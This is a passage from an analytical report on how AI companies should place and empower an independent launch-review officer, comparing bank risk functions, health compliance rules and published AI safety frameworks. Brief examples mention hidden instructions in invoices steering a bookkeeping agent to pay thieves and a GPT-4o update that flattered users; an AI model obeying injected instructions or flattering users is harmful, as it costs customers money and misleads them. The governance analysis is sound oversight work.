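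Ellul and Yerramilli, citing Landier and colleagues, raise the possibility that traders' pay is so convex that risk officers cannot restrain the traders. Convex pay rises with large gains but does not fall to match large losses.

Some invented figures show how strong this incentive can be. A trader sells protection for $10m a year, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the bank will have to pay out $1bn. The expected payout is $20m a year, so the bank loses $10m a year on average. If the trader gets a tenth of each year's reported profit and never has to give any back, he or she still earns $1m in 98 years out of 100.

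If a risk manager sets aside $20m a year against the payout, the reported profit becomes a loss and the trader's bonus disappears. The trader then has $1m a year to gain by disputing the estimate, obscuring the position or moving to a product that the manager's models do not cover. If the trader can persuade the bank that the true chance of a payout is 0.5 per cent a year, the expected payout falls to $5m and the trade appears to make $5m a year. Experience will usually seem to support the trader, because even at 2 per cent a year the chance of ten years without a payout is about 82 per cent (0.98 to the power of 10). Throughout those years the manager will have been objecting to a trade that made money.

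Protection from dismissal would let this manager keep objecting, but it would not supply the missing evidence or weaken the trader's motive. To weaken that motive, the bank would have to change the trader's pay, for example by holding back the bonus for several years. An AI company could pay part of the head of product's bonus a year after the launch, and only if no serious fault had appeared. That would help with faults that show up within the year but do little about rarer ones. It would also give the product team a reason to hide faults, so someone outside the team would have to keep the incident record.

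### From bank losses to AI accidents

A bank's risk officer is persuasive largely because they can put a figure on the danger. The bank can count its losses in dollars every day, and it has long records of how often borrowers fail to repay. An AI officer with the same rank would not have the same figures, because they often have to judge a harm that has never happened, from a kind of product that did not exist a year earlier.

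The two officers also make different kinds of decisions. A risk officer can ask traders to cut a position by a tenth, but an AI officer often has to approve or refuse a launch, though conditions and limited releases provide some middle ground. None of the bank studies measured the effect of a formal veto, so even those that favour a powerful officer offer no direct support for a veto.

Most of the studies also measure success for shareholders, using share prices and profits. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, notes that most of it assumes each bank has an ideal level of risk that maximises shareholder value. In the earlier example of a four-week delay, an officer who aimed for that level would approve the early launch at outsiders' expense. The mortgage study is the most relevant exception because it measured defaults on loans whose risk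 the lender could sell.

Repeating this research on AI companies would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and there are few companies to compare. Suppose an independent officer cuts the chance that a launch leads to a serious accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 4,700 launches with such an officer and 4,700 without. At 12 launches a year per company, that would take 39 companies in each group ten years. By then the products would have changed so much that the earliest launches might have little bearing on the latest.

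Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting smaller events, as Ellul and Yerramilli did when they used bad days on the stock market instead of bank failures. For AI companies, these might be serious faults found after launch, or changes that a company had to withdraw within a month. The companies would have to record these events in the same way. A company that looked harder would also find more of them, so a low count might mean either that the product was safe or that the company had not looked carefully.

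The bank studies justify moderate confidence that a senior, well-supported officer and an attentive board committee reduce risk somewhat. They are much weaker evidence for any particular reporting line, and they give good reason to doubt that creating the post alone will help. A company that builds a strong risk function may also have to pay for it for years before seeing a return. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had better share returns in the crisis years but not in ordinary ones, so shareholders had little reason to ask for such a function while there was still time to build it.

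## Legal, technology or risk: where the role should sit

Even if a board appoints the AI officer, sets their pay and protects their budget, the company must still place them in the legal, technology or risk department, or set up a separate office. The officer needs colleagues to learn from, people to hire and an executive to approve travel expenses. The bank studies offer little help in deciding where to put the officer, because the officers they examined already worked in risk.

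### Where companies put the work now

Surveys mostly ask about AI governance, which is broader than launch review because it also includes writing rules for staff, listing the AI tools in use and preparing for new laws. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) uses a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ran the survey, so the sample probably overstates the role of privacy teams. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, concedes in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that talking to privacy professionals introduces some bias, and says companies have no consistent model yet.

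Two other surveys asked different questions. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) asked companies who decides which AI to buy and adopt. Schellman sells audits and certification, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* asked respondents who would bear ultimate responsibility.

| Survey | Question | Leading answers |
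|---|---|---|
| Sentinella and colleagues | Which department has the main responsibility for AI governance? | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10%, ethics and compliance 6%, security 5% |
| Schellman | Who decides which AI to buy and adopt? | Chief information officer or head of IT 42%, chief data officer or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% |
| ISACA | Who would bear ultimate responsibility? | Board or executives 28%, don't know 20%, chief information or technology officer 18%, chief information security officer 13% |

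The risk department is not among the leading answers to any of these questions. Lawyers and privacy staff often do the governance work, but technology executives often decide what the company adopts, so an objection may have to pass between departments before it reaches someone who can act on it.

BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) describes four arrangements: a chief AI officer, an existing executive with a wider job, a council drawn from several departments, and business units that each answer for their own AI. BSI, which sells training in AI standards, found little evidence that any of them consistently outperforms the others. In a later summary, BSI (2026) concluded that a title matters less than whether the person or team has power, resources and reach across departments. That fits the case for a veto, a budget and board access, but it is BSI's judgement rather than a measured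 result.

### Under the general counsel

The argument for putting the AI officer in the legal department starts with the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. The general counsel is senior enough for directors to listen, knows what the law requires, and can keep frank discussion of a product's faults confidential. An AI officer in that department would supposedly share these advantages.

The claim about seniority is mostly true. General counsels often attend board meetings, and their bonuses are less likely than a head of product's to depend on one release date, so many would meet the independence condition. But the AI officer would rely on the general counsel's seniority rather than having their own. The directors may hear a milder version of the officer's objection if the general counsel presents it along with other legal matters, such as contract disputes and tax questions.

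Knowing the law helps when the law covers the danger, but it can also lead a company to treat a lawful product as safe. Suppose hidden instructions in invoices cost the bookkeeping company's customers $50,000 a year. A lawyer could add a contract clause making customers responsible for checking bank details. The company would then owe its customers less, but thieves would still take $50,000. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo at OpenAI reportedly included a claim that the legal department had cleared the model to skip a safety review.

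Confidentiality is only a limited reason to put the officer in the legal department. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that legal privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A company therefore can't make three failed product trials secret by sending the results to a lawyer. Where privilege applies, the company may hesitate to show the officer's analysis to outside testers, because sharing it could end the protection. An officer in any department can ask a lawyer for confidential advice.

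The general counsel also has to defend the company. An AI officer may need to write that a product could hurt customers, and if it does, the customers' lawyers will want that document. A general counsel therefore has good professional reasons to prefer that the warning be vague or given by phone.

### The dispute over compliance officers

American health companies have faced a similar question since the 1990s, when the federal health department's inspector general began pressing them to separate legal work from compliance, the job of looking for violations inside the company. According to JD Supra, most of the industry came to accept an independent compliance function.

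Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) explains that the inspector general had previously required this separation largely through agreements with particular companies. In November 2023, the inspector general advised health organisations in general to adopt it. A compliance officer "should not lead or report to the entity's legal or financial functions", according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The officer also should not give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does. Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) counts this among the inspector general's strongest statements on the officer's independence. Goodwin's *A Practical Look at OIG’s New Compliance Guidance* (2023) summarises the recommended reporting line: the officer should report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent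 access to the board.

The jobs of compliance officer and general counsel conflict most after something has gone wrong. A compliance officer who finds a false bill wants to know how many others there are. The general counsel has to defend the company and may not want to create more evidence against it.

The guidance is voluntary, and some companies still combine the roles. *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (Kusserow, 2023) reports that legal counsel oversees the compliance officer at 15 per cent of organisations. Kusserow, writing for a consultancy, calls this unacceptable. But the commentator Sumner points out in *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG* that no clear legal mandate stops a general counsel from also serving as compliance officer.

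There are reasonable arguments for combining the legal and compliance roles. A small company may be unable to afford two senior people, and a junior compliance officer may have less influence than a general counsel who takes compliance seriously. Managers ask lawyers for advice before they act, so the legal department may hear about trouble early. Lawyers also have reporting duties that other employees lack. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003, a lawyer who represents a listed company before the Commission and finds evidence of a serious legal violation must report it within the company, and must take it to the board if executives do not respond properly.

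That last argument is the strongest for a compliance officer, but it doesn't help an AI officer much, because the lawyer's duty covers only violations of the law. The inspector general's worry does apply to an AI officer, although it mainly concerns past misconduct. The same conflict arises when a launched product fails and the company has to decide how thoroughly to investigate.

The US Justice Department does not prescribe where compliance should sit within a company. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for prosecutors to ask about a company under investigation, including whether compliance sits in the legal department, under a business function or on its own, and why the company chose that structure. Prosecutors are also to ask whether senior managers attend compliance staff's meetings with directors, whether the company has refused requests for resources,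 and whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal. The department issued a new enforcement policy in 2026 but still expects companies to have effective compliance programmes, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

Directors could judge an AI officer's independence by the officer's record as well as the reporting line. An officer under the general counsel who has delayed two launches and received every test they asked for may well be more independent than one who reports to the board but has never changed anything.

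### Under the head of technology

The people who build an AI product usually understand it best and see its faults first. Supporters of placing the AI officer in the technology department conclude that the officer should work alongside the product's builders.

Both claims about engineers are largely true, though the people who build a product can share a blind spot. An engineer who assumed that invoices contain only invoice data may write tests based on the same assumption. Seeing problems early is the more valuable of the two advantages. A reviewer who had attended the product team's meetings would have heard about the failed trials the day they happened, and could have suggested a safeguard while the engineers were still designing the payment feature.

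Understanding the product is not a sufficient reason to place the AI officer under the chief technology officer. The product team often answers to that executive, and an AI officer whose pay the same executive sets will fail the independence condition. NASA's shuttle safety staff had a similar problem before the loss of Columbia, because they depended on the programme they were checking.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left as the groups merged (Stan, 2026).

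The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI described the change as streamlining (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

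OpenAI disputes this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

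In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks. The accounts differ on whether these people still form one team, but their independence depends more on who sets their goals and pay. A biologist who sits with the engineers but answers to Jain is in a much stronger position than one who answers to the head of a model team. If Jain in turn answers to the executive who runs research, and that executive earns a bonus for releasing models, the reporting line is not independent. It is unclear from the press accounts whether this is the case.

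The Next Web also gives the argument for splitting up a central team. Such a team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and its members may be far from the people who build the models. Many security organisations have moved their experts into engineering teams for this reason. Experts may also do more good by helping to fix faults than by only reporting them.

The disadvantage of spreading experts out is that nobody may see the combined risk. Suppose a model is fairly good at both breaking into laboratory computers and planning biological experiments. The cyber expert and the biology expert might each find the risk in their own field tolerable, although the combination is much more worrying. Somebody needs to put their findings together. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do this, but only with what the experts send it.

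In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The company could therefore still hold a model back after the reported change. But it has not said who made the decision, and a clear threshold like this one is easier to act on than a doubtful test result.

If the Financial Times is right, preparedness is the third safety structure OpenAI has dismantled, after superalignment and AGI readiness. Companies often reorganise engineering teams for ordinary reasons, so a review team inside a technology department can disappear without anyone intending to weaken review. The board could require its own approval for dissolving or splitting the AI officer's team, as it would for dismissing the officer.

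### Under the chief risk officer

Supporters of placing the AI officer in the risk department say that the department has no product to launch, is used to challenging other departments and often has a board committee that expects its reports. American bank regulators have described in some detail what makes such challenges effective.

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the quantitative models that banks use, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default. Bankers call it SR 11-7. In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve called "effective challenge" a guiding principle. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same text in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective,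 informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to make appropriate changes.

The regulators wrote that effective review of a model depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay and the company's culture support criticism. Competent reviewers have enough technical knowledge to analyse the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

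This is close to the formula of resources, authority and access in the American sentencing guidelines, but it usefully adds competence. An AI officer can have a $600,000 budget and still have nobody in the office who knows how to test an AI agent by attacking it.

The regulators also explained why a bank should not rely on a model's users to challenge it. Users tend to focus on whatever affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. A head of product will probably question a test that the agent failed more closely than one it passed.

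The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and still asks for expertise, independence and influence, but the quality of a review now depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, the commentator Oden infers that banks can defend using outside reviewers who have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers.

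This weakens any claim that good review has to come from the risk department, but the agencies still want review to be independent and tell banks to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who check it. The new guidance is also weaker evidence of what regulators require, because they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many AI problems themselves in the meantime.

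If a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has finished checking it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A similar limit would help with the Friday dispute. The bookkeeping company could launch on Friday but let the agent pay only into bank accounts that the customer has already approved. Hidden instructions could then not make the agent send money to a thief's new account, and the officer could finish the 400 trials before lifting the restriction.

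The claims made for risk departments are only partly true outside banking. A chief risk officer seldom owns a product but can still favor taking more risk, as many did before the financial crisis. Risk departments also vary in how much they challenge other teams. A large bank may have hundreds of people who review models, while a software company may have two risk staff who buy insurance and update a list of risks once a quarter. Risk managers usually count losses to the company, so they may overlook harm to outsiders, as a lawyer might.

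The risk department's most serious weakness is its lack of technical depth. A risk manager should be able to see that 100 clean trials are too few, since this takes only basic statistics, but inventing an invoice that fools the agent in a new way takes somebody who knows how such agents work. Without that person, the risk manager has to accept the engineers' explanation or refuse without a good reason. The company can hire testers for the risk department, but good ones may prefer to work among engineers, where they can learn more and are more likely to be promoted.

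### One executive to promote and police AI

Many companies already have a chief AI officer and may want to give them launch reviews too. According to BSI, companies typically create the post to drive AI strategy, speed up adoption and manage AI budgets. Schellman found a similar overlap in purchasing. At most organisations where one executive decides whether to adopt an AI tool, the same executive is accountable if it causes harm. The firm argues that a risk assessment is harder to trust when the assessor has an incentive to see their own decision as low-risk.

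There is a reasonable case for having the same officer help product teams and decide whether to withhold their launches. An officer who answers only for accidents has a reason to keep delaying launches, while one who also answers for missed benefits has to weigh both. Product teams may also be more open with an officer who helps them than with one who can only refuse.

A company can count the AI products it has in use each month, but not the accidents it avoided. Suppose a chief AI officer earns a bonus for getting 20 products into use by December, and 18 are running when the last two come up for review. If the officer refuses either one, the bonus is lost, and nobody may ever know whether the refusal prevented an accident. This can affect even an honest officer's decision in a borderline case.

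The same conflict can arise in government, which has no profit motive. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and moved regulation to the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Federal agencies have since combined the two jobs for AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 told agencies' chief AI officers to promote the use of AI and let them waive minimum safeguards for high-impact uses after a written risk assessment. Agencies must track and report these waivers, so an officer who grants too many may attract attention. But the same officer is responsible for removing obstacles to AI and for deciding whether a safeguard is too much of an obstacle.

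Schellman would leave one executive accountable and have the security, legal, compliance and business teams contribute their expertise. The executive would be better informed but could still ignore their advice. It would be better if the chief AI officer argued for the product's benefits and a separate AI officer decided whether to sign off. Neither would have to pretend to be neutral about conflicting goals, and if they disagreed, whoever held the override would hear both arguments.

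### A separate office

A company can keep the AI officer free of the loyalties of the legal, technology and risk departments by setting up a separate office under the chief executive or the board. No general counsel would then soften the officer's reports, and no technology chief could reassign the officer's testers.

An AI officer who reports to the chief executive still needs the board's protection when the chief executive strongly backs the product. But reporting directly to the board would leave the officer with no executive to defend them in everyday arguments over staff and office space.

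The other drawback is isolation. An office of three people loses a third of its staff when one resigns, and offers the other two little chance of promotion. Engineers may see the office's staff as outsiders and tell them only what the rules require. Testers who hope to return to engineering may not want to annoy their future managers, even if the board sets the AI officer's own pay.

The company can reduce the isolation by placing testers with the product team while the AI officer sets their goals and pay. Testers could spend most of the week with the team, attend its meetings and see its results as they come in. They might gradually adopt the team's attitudes, a drift that Arndorfer and Minto found at banks. Moving testers to a different product every year or so would help, but each move would lose some knowledge of the old product.

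### What the location still affects

The officer's department matters less once the officer has a veto, a protected budget and access to the board. Suppose 100 products each have one serious fault. A reviewer in the technology department would find 80 of the faults but pursue only half of them, or 40, because the department head wants to launch. A reviewer in the risk department would find only 40 but pursue nine-tenths of them, or 36.

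Now suppose the board takes over decisions about the reviewers' pay and jobs, and the technology reviewer presses three-quarters of the faults they find instead of half, raising the number pressed to 60. The risk reviewer gets a test budget and full access to the product team's results, finds 70 faults and presses 63. Each department improves by far more than the gap between them. These figures are invented, and different ones could give either department a clear lead, but each department gains most from the protection it lacked.

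Without that protection, where the role sits matters a great deal, because an officer with no veto, budget or access to directors has only as much influence as the executive they work for. A general counsel who attends every board meeting may then be a better boss than a risk officer whom nobody consults, and a separate office might be the worst choice because nobody would have to listen to it.

Even a well-protected officer will pick up some habits from the department they sit in. Lawyers tend to ask whether the company may launch a product, engineers whether it works, and risk managers whether it stays within a limit. An AI officer has to ask who could get hurt, including people who have never dealt with the company, and none of these professions reliably trains people to do that. The board could write this question into the job description, but it would still need to look for someone who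 asks it without prompting.

Where the role sits also determines which launches the officer cannot review independently. Legal departments use AI to draft contracts, and risk departments use it to detect fraud. If the officer's boss is responsible for a product, somebody else has to supervise the officer during its review. In a legal or risk department this might happen once or twice a year, but in a technology department it would happen at almost every launch.

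A separate office with testers placed among the engineers seems best for a company whose main business is AI. A smaller company could put the officer in the risk department if it has a capable one, or otherwise in the legal department, provided that the board controls the officer's job. The technology department should be the last choice.

The bookkeeping company has one lawyer and no risk department. It could use dual reporting, with the general counsel handling the AI officer's daily matters. It could also seat one of the officer's testers with the engineers.

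## What AI companies' policies and the law provide

The bookkeeping company is largely free to define its AI officer's job, because the rules for AI developers mostly apply to large companies that train their own models. Those companies have described their arrangements in safety frameworks, which governments have begun to require. The frameworks differ on who may refuse a launch, who may override the refusal, who pays for the tests, whom the reviewer answers to, and who can remove the reviewer. Some don't cover all of these points.

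These policies also cover a narrow range of harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and the company handles other dangers through separate policies. OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Neither framework would cover an agent that paid $50,000 a year to thieves, or the GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. A reviewer with strong powers under one of these policies may therefore have none over most of the company's launches.

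### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviews major contracts, oversees how the company carries out the policy, receives reports of violations and decides what unclear passages mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks and found no other that described such a post in detail.

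It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy gives the officer a veto. The chief executive and the officer together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any launch that depends on it, but the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. If a launch needs both approvals, the officer can stop it, but if the chief executive can override a refusal, the officer has little more than a right to be consulted.

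Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the joint decision concerns that report rather than each new model. To withhold a launch between reports, the officer would have to rely on the separate duty to approve "relevant" decisions. The policy doesn't define "relevant", but the officer interprets the policy and could probably read the word broadly. The reports also cover some models used internally, such as any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research.

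Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, leaving the officer with fewer fixed standards to apply. The previous version committed the company to keeping its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise because it feared that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. In each report, the company now explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

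That reasoning may be sound, but it makes a refusal harder to defend. A Qualified Person can point to a specification, while Anthropic's officer has to argue about whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The old thresholds were not easy to apply either. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out one of them for its Claude Opus 4.6 model required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

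The officer has a say in the standards. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so the officer has had many chances to propose changes.

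Directors may hear about a disputed launch too late to affect it. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the trust received the decision and the evidence behind it before a launch went ahead, according to Stelling and colleagues. The current version requires the chief executive and the officer to share these with the board and the trust "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, but not necessarily before the launch. A director who learns of a launch afterwards can ask Anthropic to withdraw the model, but can no longer ask for another week of tests before release. Directors also receive employees' feedback on the report, so they should see objections that the chief executive and the officer rejected.

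The board and the trust must both approve a report when the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision. The argument is that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Outside approval makes sense here because a company in a race can nearly always make this argument. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can decide whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval.

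The officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy does not guarantee a specific budget for tests. It also does not specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them, and it includes no stated protection for a good officer whom the chief executive wants to replace with a more agreeable one. Staff have some protection against a bad officer, because the policy requires a complaint about the officer to reach at least one director and protects employees who report violations from retaliation.

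The policy does not name the officer. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A chief science officer helps direct the research that produces the models, so a person with both jobs reviews work they are partly responsible for. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged in the first line or the second. Combining it with a senior research job suggests the first. But a chief executive would find it hard to ignore or dismiss a co-founder, and a leading scientist does not have to accept the engineers' explanations on trust.

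### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the chief executive has most of the power over launches and the people who review them. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision on each launch and provides the resources for carrying out the framework.

The group cannot even delay a launch. The framework lets company leaders decide without the group's participation, so it has no power to "filibuster". If the group received its last test results on Thursday evening, the chief executive could still launch on Friday. This rule prevents a slow or stubborn committee from blocking a product by doing nothing, but a fixed review period would have done that too.

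Members serve for one year, and company leaders can reappoint them. In April 2025, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the terms balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. But a member who opposes a launch may need the chief executive's support for reappointment within months. The framework does not name the members. Obsolete reported that the chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years.

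The group has more power over what gets reviewed. The framework covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, as well as significant changes to how an existing model is released, such as publishing its weights. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the group decides, so a product team cannot exempt its own work. The group can also request more tests or an outside expert's opinion, although company leaders do not have to wait for the results.

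### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee has much more power over OpenAI's launches. Its original members included chief executive Sam Altman and several senior employees, according to Obsolete. By September 2024 Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was to become its chair.

The committee's current powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a nonprofit-controlled public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain has examined one by one. Under these, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees safety and security across the business, and can require changes, including halting a release. It has already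 used this authority to delay models.

This comes close to a final veto, since the agreements don't state that the chief executive can override the committee. But the nonprofit's board could presumably overrule its own committee, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could stop a product with an ordinary fault, such as an agent that pays thieves.

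Under another concession, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In the earlier example of a four-week delay, directors who followed this rule would ignore the $3.6m the company gained by launching early. The rule addresses the main reason a careful company might launch too early, but it applies only to directors, so it helps only if the dispute reaches them.

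Part-time directors need staff to use these powers well, and the agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had such staff, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

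Not For Private Gain criticizes the restructuring, and a lack of public evidence does not prove that the committee has no help. The agreement on staff and services is not public, and the company may be lending the committee employees. But borrowed employees would have the same problem as NASA's shuttle safety staff.

The committee has since gained an expert member, Paul Christiano, appointed by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded a research organisation in the same field. He joins the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to fulfil one of the concessions, a promise to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit. An expert director should depend less on management's summaries but cannot replace full-time staff.

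### Two frameworks at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is older than the restructuring, allows the board to reverse a launch decision but does not mention the committee's right to halt a release. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, despite a commitment to review it at least once a year.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised to update the text before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that the company instead gave Astra the critical rating while the old text was still in place, so its staff had to choose safeguards without a published standard.

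OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring staff to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize these practices. If it adopts one, reviewers could have a say months before a launch, while the model is still in training.

Safety work can get substantial funding when a company's leaders support it. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. But the April 2025 framework guarantees no amount for monitoring or tests, so future leaders could cut this spending without breaching the framework.

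In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU code. California can fine OpenAI for violating this framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards. OpenAI says the two documents are complementary and the Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires. Both accounts may be right, but they imply that the Safety Advisory Group's role depends largely on a voluntary document.

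### Five other companies

The other frameworks are less specific about who reviews a launch. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The members of these bodies may be independent and powerful, or they may be the executives who want the launch.

Microsoft gives designated senior executives the authority to manage risk. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define the role. The company's arrangements are subject to independent internal audit, which most of the other frameworks lack.

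Meta's framework mentions a leadership team that takes part in decisions. The framework also commits the company to stopping development if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it describes. A reviewer would have to show both that the model is dangerous and that nobody could do the same harm without it.

xAI's August 2025 framework leaves the procedure for launch decisions vague. The company "may" shut down a system if the risk is serious enough, so a reviewer could not cite a rule requiring it to. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI much more credit for protecting whistleblowers, so a reviewer there might find it easier to report a bad launch than to stop it.

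G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, provides the clearest example of a management committee. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of the four has a product executive's title. The board receives test results at least every six months. But it is part of management, and its independence depends on who sets its members' pay.

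Some companies outside this group also have useful arrangements. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Amazon sends reports of dangerous capabilities to the chief security officer and a company lawyer as well as the executive in charge of developing the model, so people outside the product side also receive the warning.

The table is based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, Not For Private Gain's account of the 2025 agreements, and Stelling and colleagues' account of the other five frameworks. A dash means the answer is not in these sources.

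| Company and reviewer | Who may refuse a launch? | Who may override? | Who pays for tests? | Whom does the reviewer answer to? | Who can remove the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Officer and chief executive decide together | – | Officer oversees resources; no fixed sum | –; board and trust receive decisions | – |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Group only recommends | Chief executive or delegate decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | –; leaders control reappointment each year |
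| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Committee can halt a release | – | Company must give the nonprofit resources | Nonprofit's board | – |
| Google DeepMind: unnamed governance bodies | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft: designated senior executives | Apparently these executives | – | – | – | – |
| Meta: leadership team | Apparently this team | – | – | – | – |
| xAI: no clear reviewer | – | – | – | – | – |
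| G42: Frontier AI Governance Board | Apparently this board | – | – | – | – |

The last column, on protection from dismissal, has the fewest entries. It may also matter most, because a veto is weak if the company can easily dismiss the officer who holds it. Companies may have rules on dismissal in unpublished employment contracts or committee charters, but Facebook's privacy order shows that a company can state such a rule publicly.

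### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research institute that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered four equally weighted areas, including risk governance. One researcher gave the first governance scores, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

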